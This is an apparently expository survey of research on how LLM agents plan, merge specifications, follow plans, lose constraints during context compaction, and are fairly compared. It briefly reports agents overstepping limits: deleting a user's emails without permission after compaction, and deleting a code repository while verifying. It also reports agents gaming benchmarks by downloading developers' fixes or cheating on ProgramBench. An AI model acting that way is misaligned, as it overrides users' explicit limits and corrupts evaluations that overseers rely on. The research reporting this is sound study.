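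Lee and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, on three planning tasks. In TravelPlanner, the model has to write a complete itinerary within a budget. In Trip Planning, it has to find a route between cities with direct flights, and in Meeting Planning, it has to schedule a day that includes as many friends as possible. All the methods except the single attempt used the scoring program. Best-of-N could also generate up to 800 plans, and repeated revision started with ten plans and produced up to 80 versions of each.

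| Task | One attempt | Best-of-N | Repeated revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 55.6% ($0.47) | 82.8% ($2.75) | 95.6% ($0.29) |
| Trip Planning | 20.6% | 77.2% ($0.10) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 96.2% ($0.17) |
| Meeting Planning | 20.8% | 69.4% ($0.39) | 62.0% ($2.53) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

Mind Evolution had the highest success rate on all three tasks and cost far less than repeated revision. It also cost less than best-of-N on TravelPlanner, but it cost more on the other two tasks, even though both methods had the same limit on the number of plans. Using the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the problems still unsolved raised the success rates to 100%, 100% and 98.4%.

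It is less clear how much recombination contributed. In the main ablations, TravelPlanner success rose from 46.1% in the most basic version to 71.1% with the critic, 76.1% with task-specific advice and 91.1% with written feedback from the scoring program. A further change to how the islands restart brought it to 95.6%. All of these versions used recombination, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The closest comparison without it is the repeated-revision baseline, but that baseline also kept working on weak plans instead of dropping them. A version that selected the best plans but gave each new plan only one parent would separate the effect of recombination from that of selection.

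The method depends heavily on its scoring program, which Lee and colleagues adapted from the benchmark's own grading code. The program's feedback reveals TravelPlanner rules that the request doesn't state, such as returning to the starting city and not visiting a restaurant twice. Lee and colleagues suggest that best-of-N did so badly on TravelPlanner because it never uses this feedback. Mind Evolution therefore shows how well a model can search for a plan once somebody has written a complete, checkable specification.

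A scoring program for planning problems can be simple. In *EvoPlan* (2026), which evolves plans for robots, a plan that the validator VAL accepts scores 1. Any other plan scores 0.1 + 0.7 × k/n, where n is its number of actions and k is the number that run before the first failure. A ten-action plan that fails on its ninth action scores 0.66. This rewards plans that nearly work, but it also ranks a plan with one bad early step below one that fails near the end, even if the early step is easier to fix.

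A score alone doesn't show which parts of a plan are worth keeping. *GRAFT* (2026), which evolves the programs that control agents, gives an example of two programs that each solve half of a set of number puzzles but fail in different ways. The model that combines programs therefore receives each program's score and samples of what the program did.

### Recombining without an outside score

Most requests don't come with a scoring program. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, left the scoring out altogether. Their method works as follows:

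1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. The program draws 16 random groups of four from them.
3. For each group, the model reads the four solutions and writes an improved one.
4. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and the process repeats, usually ten times.
5. The program picks one of the final solutions at random.

A solution with a wrong answer may still contain a useful step that the model can reuse. If only one of the 16 solutions has the key idea, that solution will appear in four of the next groups on average, with about a 1% chance of appearing in none. Whether the idea then spreads depends on whether the model identifies it as useful.

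The small model Qwen3-4B gave these results, with the voting baseline allowed as many solutions in total as the full method:

| Method | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | SuperGPQA (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Ten rounds of self-refinement | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | Not applicable | 48.2% |
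| One round of recombination | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Full method | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Recombination beat voting on both mathematics contests, but not on the multiple-choice knowledge questions. The comparison doesn't count the computation used for reading, although the model must read four old solutions to write each new one. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%.

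The method also loses variety over the rounds, because common ideas replace rare ones. Accuracy rises toward the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 solutions is right, then stops improving. On the coding problems, that share fell by 6% to 8% over the rounds, so the model was sometimes discarding its only correct solution. A larger population raises the maximum accuracy, but good ideas take more rounds to spread.

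These experiments recombined answers to problems with clear goals, so they don't test whether the method can correct a shared misreading of a request.

### Why specifications are harder to merge

Solutions to a mathematics problem are relatively easy to combine, because the result only has to reach one right answer and the model can discard everything else. Specifications are harder to combine because all their requirements must hold at once, and some that are sensible alone may conflict. For example, unifying OpenRefine's definitions of whitespace would conflict with leaving CSV import unchanged.

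Suppose five agents write specifications for the OpenRefine bug. In this invented example, each has a 40% chance of including the CSV requirement and, independently, a 20% chance of adding the unnecessary whitespace requirement.

| Merging rule | Includes the CSV requirement | Includes the needless requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Use one agent's specification | 40% | 20% |
| Keep everything that any agent listed | 92% | 67% |
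| Keep what at least three agents listed | 32% | 6% |

Keeping every proposed requirement nearly always recovers the CSV requirement, but 62% of the time the merged specification also contains a requirement that contradicts it. A majority rule removes most of the unnecessary requirements, but is even more likely than a single agent to miss the CSV requirement. Vote counts don't show whether a rare requirement is an insight or a mistake, so the merged list still needs pruning against evidence.

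Prompts for merging plans usually have a different aim. *SkillFusion* (2026) combines conflicting instructions for agents into one directive that states when each applies, then checks that the directive violates neither original. For OpenRefine, that could produce "use the Unicode definition for TSV and the current one for CSV". This removes the contradiction, but the agent now has to build something nobody requested. In *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation*, the agent that merges plans must resolve contradictions by preferring the most robust, efficient and functionally complete parts, which also favours doing more. *ArgRE* (2026) merges near-duplicate requirements from several agents and rejects circular dependencies between goals, but a needless requirement can pass both checks.

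Merging can also lose requirements. In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026), a model merged several software designs and replaced one design's detailed section on error handling with a general passage on scalability and security. Another merging method condensed three designs of about 33,000 characters each into one of 20,420, reducing detailed rules to summaries. Having a different model review a single design worked better, improving 10 of the 12 qualities the researchers scored.

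The outcome can also vary between runs. In *S-Bus* (2026), GPT-4o-mini merged each of 45 pairs of conflicting texts twice with the same prompt. For two thirds of the pairs, the two merged versions had a word overlap below 0.6, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The two versions may still express the same requirements, but a team relying on a merged specification would have to check.

### Tests of merged plans

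A few experiments have combined plans and measured the results when an agent carried them out. In the clearest one, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), merging five plans into one before execution raised the number of computer tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361. The merged plan kept the different approaches as alternatives, so the agent could switch if one failed. This avoids the main difficulty with specifications, because the alternatives don't all have to work at once.

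The baseline wrote only one plan, so the two methods did not use equal compute. Ordinary planning completed 133 tasks when given up to five separate attempts. Merging therefore gave about half the improvement of allowing up to four extra attempts, without making the agent start again after each failure.

SWE-Debate also merged five plans before editing any code, but the gain from its debate stage includes the effects of both the agents' criticism and the merging.

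*IdleSpec* (2026) combines plans during a task. While the agent waits for a tool, it drafts several possible next steps, some assuming the tool will succeed and others that it will fail. It then reads them all alongside the actual result. On two sets of research questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy by 5.1 points to 55.6%. The drafts were more useful as suggestions, since forcing the agent to follow one could make it do worse.

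No published experiment appears to have compared software built from several merged specifications with software built from one agent's specification. The closest evidence comes from merging code. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), researchers steered separate agents towards incompatible choices, then had them write parts of 53 programs. Simply joining the parts produced no working programs. When an agent merged them with only a minimal specification, the programs passed 52.7% of the tests. Giving the agent a list of the conflicts did not improve this, but a full specification raised the pass rate by 36.2 points because it showed which of the incompatible choices was right. An agent merging specifications has no such document, so it would have to resolve each conflict using the code, the tests or the user's input.

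## Whether agents follow the specification they have written

A better specification improves the result only if the agent acts on it. In the SpecFirst experiments, 52% of the failed tests the researchers examined came from code that did not follow a correct specification. Most agents receive their specification or plan as text in a prompt, and the software that runs them does not enforce it.

### How closely coding agents follow a standard plan

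Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in software projects. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases:

1. *Navigate:* find and read the relevant code.
2. *Reproduce:* write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. *Patch:* edit the code.
4. *Validate:* run that test again and write new ones.

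The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives: no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with extra phases, one with the phases in a different order, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. A program assigned each of the agent's actions to a phase and calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Coverage* is the share of planned phases that occurred at least once.
- *Order* is the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
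- *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

Compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

For example, an agent that reads the code, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63.

With the standard plan, the four models had these results on SWE-bench Verified:

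| Model | Resolve rate | Compliance when resolved | Compliance when unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

For three of the models, successful runs followed the plan slightly more closely than unsuccessful ones, and the difference was statistically significant for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which makes compliance look less useful than it was. On the hardest tasks, compliance averaged 0.83 in its successful runs and 0.68 in its unsuccessful ones.

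Changing the plan gives better evidence of cause and effect. Every model resolved fewer tasks without a plan. Devstral-small's resolve rate fell only slightly, because it mostly went through the same four phases anyway. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models usually just read the code and patched it, and DeepSeek-R1's resolve rate fell substantially. The plan had evidently helped DeepSeek-R1, even though the model had followed it loosely.

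When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently and resolved fewer tasks than they did with no plan. The models may have treated the list of phases as complete. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because in 349 tasks it kept writing commands in the wrong format until the run ended, which has little to do with the plan's quality.

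Agents also ignored some instructions. When the plan said to patch the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still reproduced it first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the resolve rate of all four models.

The standard plan is the same for every bug, and the compliance scores don't measure what the agent does within each phase. An agent could go through all four phases in order, score 1, and still change OpenRefine's CSV import. The study therefore measures how well agents follow a general way of working, which is easier to check than whether they meet a particular specification.

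### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that agents had written for individual tasks. The agent first chose one of four planning modes:

- *Predefined:* write a complete plan and follow it without changes.
- *Sequential:* carry out one step at a time and revise the remaining steps.
- *Hierarchical:* divide the task into subgoals and give them to separate workers.
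- *Search:* write several plans, carry out each one separately and have a judge pick the best run.

In one condition, an ordinary agent loop received the plan in its prompt and picked one action at a time. A program checked whether the planned steps had happened in order, allowing for extra actions between them. Oota and colleagues report that 22% to 45% of runs passed this check on three of the four benchmarks, although one model's rate was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

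These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step.

In another condition, each mode had its own *executor*, a program that controls which step comes next. The hierarchical executor, for instance, hands out the subgoals one by one, so the agent can't skip ahead. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had these success rates:

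| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena (web tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no plan | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary loop with a plan | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Executor for the mode the agent chose | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Best single mode for every task | 0.92 (search) | 0.44 (hierarchical) | 0.58 (search) |
| At least one of the four modes succeeds | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

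Using the best mode for each task produced the largest gains over the ordinary loop with a plan, 44 percentage points on ALFWorld and 8 on SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers could identify that mode only after trying all four. When the agent's own choice determined the executor, the gains were smaller, and there was no gain on WebArena.

Search also benefits from making several attempts. To control for this, the researchers ran the ordinary loop three times without a plan and had the same judge pick the best run. Search still scored 0.12 to 0.38 higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model, so extra attempts explain only part of its success.

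Plan quality does not explain the difference in success either. On ALFWorld, a judging model gave DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop an average score of 2.84 out of 3 and its search plans 2.53, although the search plans led to far more successes. Across individual tasks, plan quality was only weakly related to success.

### Why choosing a planning mode remains difficult

The best mode depends on both the environment and the model. On ALFWorld, search worked best for DeepSeek and Qwen, and the hierarchical mode for Gemma. On SWE-bench Verified, the hierarchical mode worked best for all three models.

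Oota and colleagues tested whether the models were matching modes to tasks by shuffling each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each mode the same. The real choices did no better than the shuffled ones. The models evidently had general preferences, but there was no reliable sign that they chose modes to suit particular tasks. Letting DeepSeek reason before choosing lowered its ALFWorld success rate from 0.72 to 0.66, but showing it examples of tasks and suitable modes then raised the rate to 0.81.

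Choosing a mode separately for each task may also gain little. An ideal chooser, which picks a mode that solves the task whenever there is one, would have solved 95% of the ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek. But on three of the benchmarks, repeated attempts with the best single mode did about as well as the ideal chooser, so most of the apparent benefit of choosing well came from having more attempts. A developer may do better to test the modes in an environment in advance and use the best one for every task there.

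### How a specification gets lost

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long run, the specification becomes a small part of a record full of code, command output and error messages. Liu and colleagues suspect that this weakens the original plan's influence, which would explain why repeating the plan helped.

When the context window is nearly full, most agents write a summary of the work so far and continue from it, which is called *compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using ProgramBench, where the instructions forbid copying the original program, building a wrapper around it or using the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction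 to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that disappears rarely returns. The average number of rules missing from a summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Compaction summaries omit some kinds of requirements more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6.2% of those about features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. "Leave CSV import unchanged" belongs to the last group. An agent can often recover a missing feature requirement by looking at its half-finished code, but the code contains no trace of an instruction to leave something alone.

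Losing rules in compaction may not affect a benchmark score. Salle and colleagues found that compacting more often made no measurable difference to task performance for the two models with the largest context windows and enough compactions to judge. They also found that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of harm. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The compaction summary had omitted the constraint in 28 of those 30. Repeating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions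 with deletions to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

A summary can also change a requirement while appearing to keep it. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asked an agent to send a friend film titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

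New discoveries can also displace the goal. An agent that spends an hour reading about OpenRefine's two definitions of whitespace may start treating their inconsistency as the bug it was asked to fix. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides related evidence from a simulated stock-trading task, in which recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure but often abandoned it when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Both the stated goal and the earlier actions in the record apparently influenced them.

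Agents can keep track of a goal and still fail to meet it. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents planned and built browser games, typically over several hours and hundreds of tool calls. They rarely lost track of the goal, but the best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of the games' required functions.

### Keeping the specification available

The simplest remedy is not to summarise the original request. *RECAP* (2026) describes a compaction method that keeps the task prompt word for word and adds the summary after it. This protects everything in the first message, but not instructions the user gives later.

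Wang and colleagues address that problem with a separate list. A small language model reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint to the list, which the system adds to every summary. This method kept more than 90% of constraints in three kinds of long conversation, whereas ordinary compaction kept an average of 17%. A model then asked to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it, which is close to guessing.

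An agent can also keep its specification in a file, but it has to reread it. Salle and colleagues saved the entire conversation to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve performance, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A short specification would be easier to reread than a complete transcript, but they did not test one. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective record of the current problem, important decisions and unfinished work, with a short brief for the agent's next decisions. The paper reports better results on long coding tasks, but also some cases in which the changes broke working code.

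Checkpoints can prompt the agent to compare its work with the request. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of checkpoint with seven models. Reminders to check recent edits raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but changed it by −0.3 to 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. A separate critic that received the original task raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

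It also matters what the agent checks. In 75.3% of the failed runs in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, one agent's new merging routine passed its test, but the live service still used the old behaviour. For OpenRefine, an agent should therefore import a real TSV file and a real CSV file instead of testing only the function it has edited. Linking each requirement to a test like this also makes unchecked requirements easy to spot.

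An agent may need more than one round of checking to make its code match a specification. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a large restructuring in which an agent repeatedly compared the code with a fixed specification. The agent made 116 corrections over 17 rounds, including 10 in the first and 21 in the fourth. This was a single project, and some corrections may have fixed problems that earlier ones introduced.

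### A harness that separates the objective from the plan

An agent *harness* is the software around a language model that gives it instructions, tools and a way to carry on working. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, built one that stores three things separately: the user's original objective, a plan that can change, and a record of completed work. It runs as follows:

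1. A planner divides the objective into tasks and states which tasks depend on others.
2. A program checks the plan's structure, for example for tasks that depend on each other in a circle.
3. Workers carry out the tasks and record their results and any files they produced.
4. A reviewer compares the results with the original objective, then either submits them or requests specific repairs.
5. Workers make the repairs, and the reviewer checks again, up to a set limit.

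Because the reviewer works from the original request, it can catch a worker that has completed its assigned task but not met the user's requirements. In one case, a worker had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The new query returned the same 500 rows when printed, but two columns contained text instead of whole numbers. The reviewer noticed and asked for whole numbers, and the corrected query passed the official tests. In another case, the reviewer found that text recovered from a 3D printer file had a capital letter that should have been lowercase.

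In a task that involved a Windows virtual machine (a simulated computer), the desktop was working until keyboard and restart tests during a review disrupted it. A repair worker restored the expected picture on the screen but reported that the interface was still stuck. The official checks passed despite the damage. Similarly, in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an agent with extra instructions to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component required for the task, and the agent failed a task it had passed without those instructions. In both cases, checking the work changed the environment, so it would have been safer to run the checks in a throwaway copy.

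The harness passed 83 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (93.3%). Joshi and colleagues did not test its parts separately, so the score doesn't show how much preserving the objective helped. Their closest comparison used 53 medical questions. With workers set to use Claude Fable 5, the harness raised the average score by 19.9 points over a direct answer, but five questions accounted for 12.8 of those points, and the median change was −1.5. The average cost rose from $0.29 to $2.13 per question. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the worker, the average score fell by 1.1 points.

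### When an agent should depart from its plan

A plan is a way to meet the specification, so an agent may have good reason to change the plan after learning something new. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans for ALFWorld averaged 13 steps. The agent completed every step in only 37% of tasks but succeeded in 84%, so in at least 47% of tasks it succeeded without finishing its plan. With sequential plans, it completed every step but succeeded in only 63% of tasks.

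Following a plan can prevent success. Liu and colleagues found bugs that SWE-agent fixed only when it had no plan. With the standard plan, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test and kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Only 4 to 16 tasks per model consistently showed this pattern, and the researchers suspect the models may have seen some of the fixes in training.

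An agent has much less freedom to change the specification than to change its plan. Suppose it plans to fix the OpenRefine bug by turning off Univocity's whitespace stripping, then finds that the installed version has no such setting. It can use a different parser, because the user asked for correct TSV import, not a particular method. But if it discovers a similar fault in CSV import, it should report the fault without fixing it, since the requirement to preserve CSV import still applies. If two requirements turn out to conflict, the agent should ask the user which one matters more.

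An agent may also skip a step just because it is difficult. One safeguard is to identify the requirement behind the step and find another way to check it. For example, an agent that cannot run its planned CSV import test could run the project's existing CSV tests instead. If no other check is possible, it should tell the user that CSV import remains untested.

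## Results compared with acting at once and with reviewing afterwards

An agent that plans first usually makes more model calls than one that acts at once, and researchers often also give it different tools or more attempts. If it solves more tasks, any of these differences could be the reason.

### What a fair test needs

Both agents should use the same model, tools and amount of compute, because a difference in compute can change the result. Teams of agents usually use more tokens than a single agent, but in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the single agent did as well or better when both had the same reasoning budget.

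Token budgets are hard to match exactly when agents decide how many steps to take. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares web agents with extra modules to a plain agent that gets extra steps instead, up to 15 in total. The match is only approximate, but the plain agent usually used no more tokens than the others.

The deliberating model should not grade its own results, and neither agent should be able to look up the answer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gave coding agents web access in its early runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

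Even a well-matched test can mislead if it is small. For an agent that succeeds on a share p of n tasks:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A success rate of 55% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If two equally good agents each attempt their own set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 7 points, and the scores will differ by more than 14 points about one time in 20.

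Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the noise, because only the tasks that exactly one of them solves affect the difference in their scores. If there are d such tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √d tasks. Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on 45 hard tasks, and the outcome typically changed on 13% of them. At that rate, a rerun on 100 tasks would change 13 outcomes, for a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Tian's comparisons of WiseSpec with Claude Code used 100 tasks each, so any one of the smaller gains could be chance.

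Liu and Han therefore recommend that any comparison between agents also include results from rerunning the same agent. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five.

### Planning tasks with hidden rules

In their October 2026 study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a validator to check every plan against the task's hidden rules, so no model graded its own plans. The 50 tasks ranged from stacking blocks to finding beds for hospital patients, and ten had no solution. They tested four models, each with six prompting strategies for writing a complete plan and three agent architectures for acting step by step, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

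With the *direct* prompt, the model writes the plan immediately. *Chain-of-thought* has it reason in free text first, and *Plan-and-Solve* has it sketch 4 to 10 subgoals. *Step-Back*, the closest of the six to writing a specification, has it list 6 to 12 constraints. *Self-Refine* adds up to three rounds of criticism and revision, and *Tree of Thoughts* searches through partial plans. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks:

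| Strategy | Tokens compared with direct | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1× | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 3× | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2× | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| Step-Back | 2× | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Self-Refine | 5× | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
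| Tree of Thoughts | 22× | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |

Chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve look useful for three of the four models, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers compared five strategies with the direct prompt on four models. In 20 independent comparisons with no real effects, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level, so the correction sets a stricter threshold for each. With only 40 tasks, a gain had to reach 25 points to meet that threshold, and the largest was 20. The study was therefore too small to confirm gains of the size it found. With GPT-4o, chain-of-thought solved nine tasks that the direct prompt had failed and failed only one that the direct prompt had solved, which may well be a real improvement.

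The evidence against the strategies that use more computation is more consistent. Averaged over the models, Tree of Thoughts scored 28% and Self-Refine 34%, compared with 35% for the direct prompt. However, the researchers allowed Self-Refine to report only mechanical faults, such as unknown names, wrong arguments and bad formatting. The most common fault, an action that was impossible at that point in the plan, appeared in 46% to 64% of plans under every strategy. The critic in Bohnet and colleagues' experiments looked for this kind of fault, and it helped.

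The study also compares planning with acting at once. Under ReAct, the simplest of the three agent architectures, the model reasons briefly, takes one action, and repeats. All four models did worse this way than when they wrote a whole plan from the direct prompt. GPT-4o fell from 57.5% to 40.0%, which was still the best result for any acting agent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 45.0% to 32.5%. The acting agents also used about 17 times as many tokens. In this test an impossible action ended the attempt, and a more forgiving environment would favour the acting agent.

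Adding a critic that reviewed each action before the agent took it did not raise any model's score. This was partly because each proposal the critic rejected used up one of the agent's limited calls. Agents with a critic ran out of calls in 15.0% of their attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 0.6% for agents without one.

Deliberation rarely revealed that a goal was impossible. The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and no strategy or architecture changed this rate much.

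All four models are old. The GPT-4o versions date from July and August 2024, and the Gemini 2.0 models are also several generations behind. The researchers chose models that do not reason at length before answering, because the strategies were designed for such models. They ran each combination only once.

### Planning before coding or reviewing afterwards

*Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) compares two ways of pairing the same models. In the first, a 32-billion-parameter general model analysed a programming problem, and then a 14-billion-parameter coding model wrote the solution. In the second, the coding model wrote a solution, the larger model reviewed it, and the coding model fixed any faults. The main test was HumanEval+, a set of 164 problems that each require a single Python function.

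| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 78.0% |
| Larger model alone | 84.1% |
| Plan, then code | 75.6% |
| Code, then review and fix | 87.8% |
| Code, review, fix and retry on visible examples | 90.2% |

Planning reduced the number of problems solved by four, and review increased it by 16. The drop of four is too small to show that planning does harm. On the benchmark's original, less thorough tests, planning led to failure on 15 problems that had been solved without it and to success on 14 that had not. With 29 changed outcomes, the standard error is about five problems, so planning had no detectable effect.

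Running the code once would have exposed the errors in many of the 15 broken solutions. In seven of them, the plan suggested a library function and the coding model used it without importing it. Miller supplied a list of allowed imports in the review method but mentions no such list for planning, which may account for part of the gap. In another problem, a parameter name was deliberately misspelled as "delimeter". The planner corrected the spelling, so the finished function no longer matched the calls in the tests. Two more solutions failed because the planner had invented edge cases, an error that pruning should have caught.

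The gain from review is also smaller against a stronger baseline, as the review method solved only six more problems than the larger model did alone. Miller turned on that model's reasoning mode for planning and reviewing but not when it worked alone. With reasoning on, the larger model might have matched the pair by itself.

The benefit of review depended on how detailed the problem description was. HumanEval+ problems come with types, detailed descriptions and examples. Most of the 378 problems in MBPP+, a second set, have one line of description and one example, and review raised the score only from 67.5% to 69.8%. Miller then had the larger model add examples, types and edge cases to the description before reviewing, and the score stayed at 69.8%. A reviewer needs something to compare the code with, and in this case details invented by a model did not help in the way that details written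 by a person did.

Miller suggests that review works better because a complaint about a particular line is easier to act on than general advice about an algorithm. This is plausible, but single functions also suit review unusually well, since very little work is lost when one is thrown away. An agent may lose hours of work if a reviewer rejects the basic approach of a large restructuring, and reviewing an email after it has been sent is too late to prevent a mistake.

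Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) used a bigger task, building a website where people log in, upload documents and comment on them. Three coding agents each built it once in default mode and once in plan mode. Whenever an agent asked a question, the tester accepted the recommended option. The experiment is more useful as a case study, because one run per combination is too few to show whether plan mode makes code safer, and Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed all six websites, had written two of them.

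In all six versions, any logged-in user could open everyone else's documents. The request had not said who should be able to see a document, and the planning sessions covered topics such as frameworks and hosting but not access. The reviewer found the problem in every version, but had to assume that documents should be private, which is not true of every document portal. The user could have specified the access rules in one sentence before any agent started.

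In the same experiment, the comparison depended heavily on the outcome measure. When the agent used the model Composer 2.5, an automatic security scanner reported 29 possible faults in the default version and two in the plan-mode version. Yet the plan-mode version had the most dangerous flaw of the six. If the website's owner forgot to set a secret key for signing logins, the site would use one written in the code without warning, and anyone who knew that key could pose as an administrator.

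### Web tasks that failed without a plan

Planning could also let an agent complete some tasks that it would otherwise always fail. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, looked for such tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They ran an agent without a plan on 381 tasks, using five models and giving each model five attempts per task. All 25 attempts failed on 158 of the tasks.

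They then gave the agents plans for these 158 tasks. A planning model received the goal and a screenshot of the first screen, and wrote a plan in one of four formats: numbered steps, a checklist, simplified program code or a paragraph of prose. A second model carried out the plan. Between them, the agents with plans solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues attribute all of these successes to planning.

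That conclusion needs a control, because they selected tasks with 25 failed attempts and then gave the planning agents far more than 25 attempts at each. Nine pairings of planner and executor, with five runs in each of four formats, made 180 attempts per task. Three agents that rewrote their plan at every step added another 15.

Suppose an agent without a plan has a 1% chance of solving a certain task on each attempt. It has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row, which would put the task in the "impossible" set. Given another 195 attempts, still without a plan, it would have an 86% chance of solving the task at least once.

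Zambrano and colleagues report no such rerun. They acknowledge that more attempts could shrink the set, which had already fallen from 188 tasks after one run per model to 158 after five. They also argue that chance cannot explain the gains, because their confidence intervals for the planning agents' scores lie above zero. But those intervals come only from runs with plans, so they don't show what further runs without plans would have achieved.

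Some of the improvement is probably still real. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote its plans as prose and carried them out itself, it solved eight tasks at least once and succeeded in 75% of its attempts at them. An agent with a 75% chance of success would fail five times in a row only about once in a thousand. Something in the new set-up must have helped, but the plan was not the only change. The agents with plans also chose their actions without randomness, while the earlier agents' choices were partly random.

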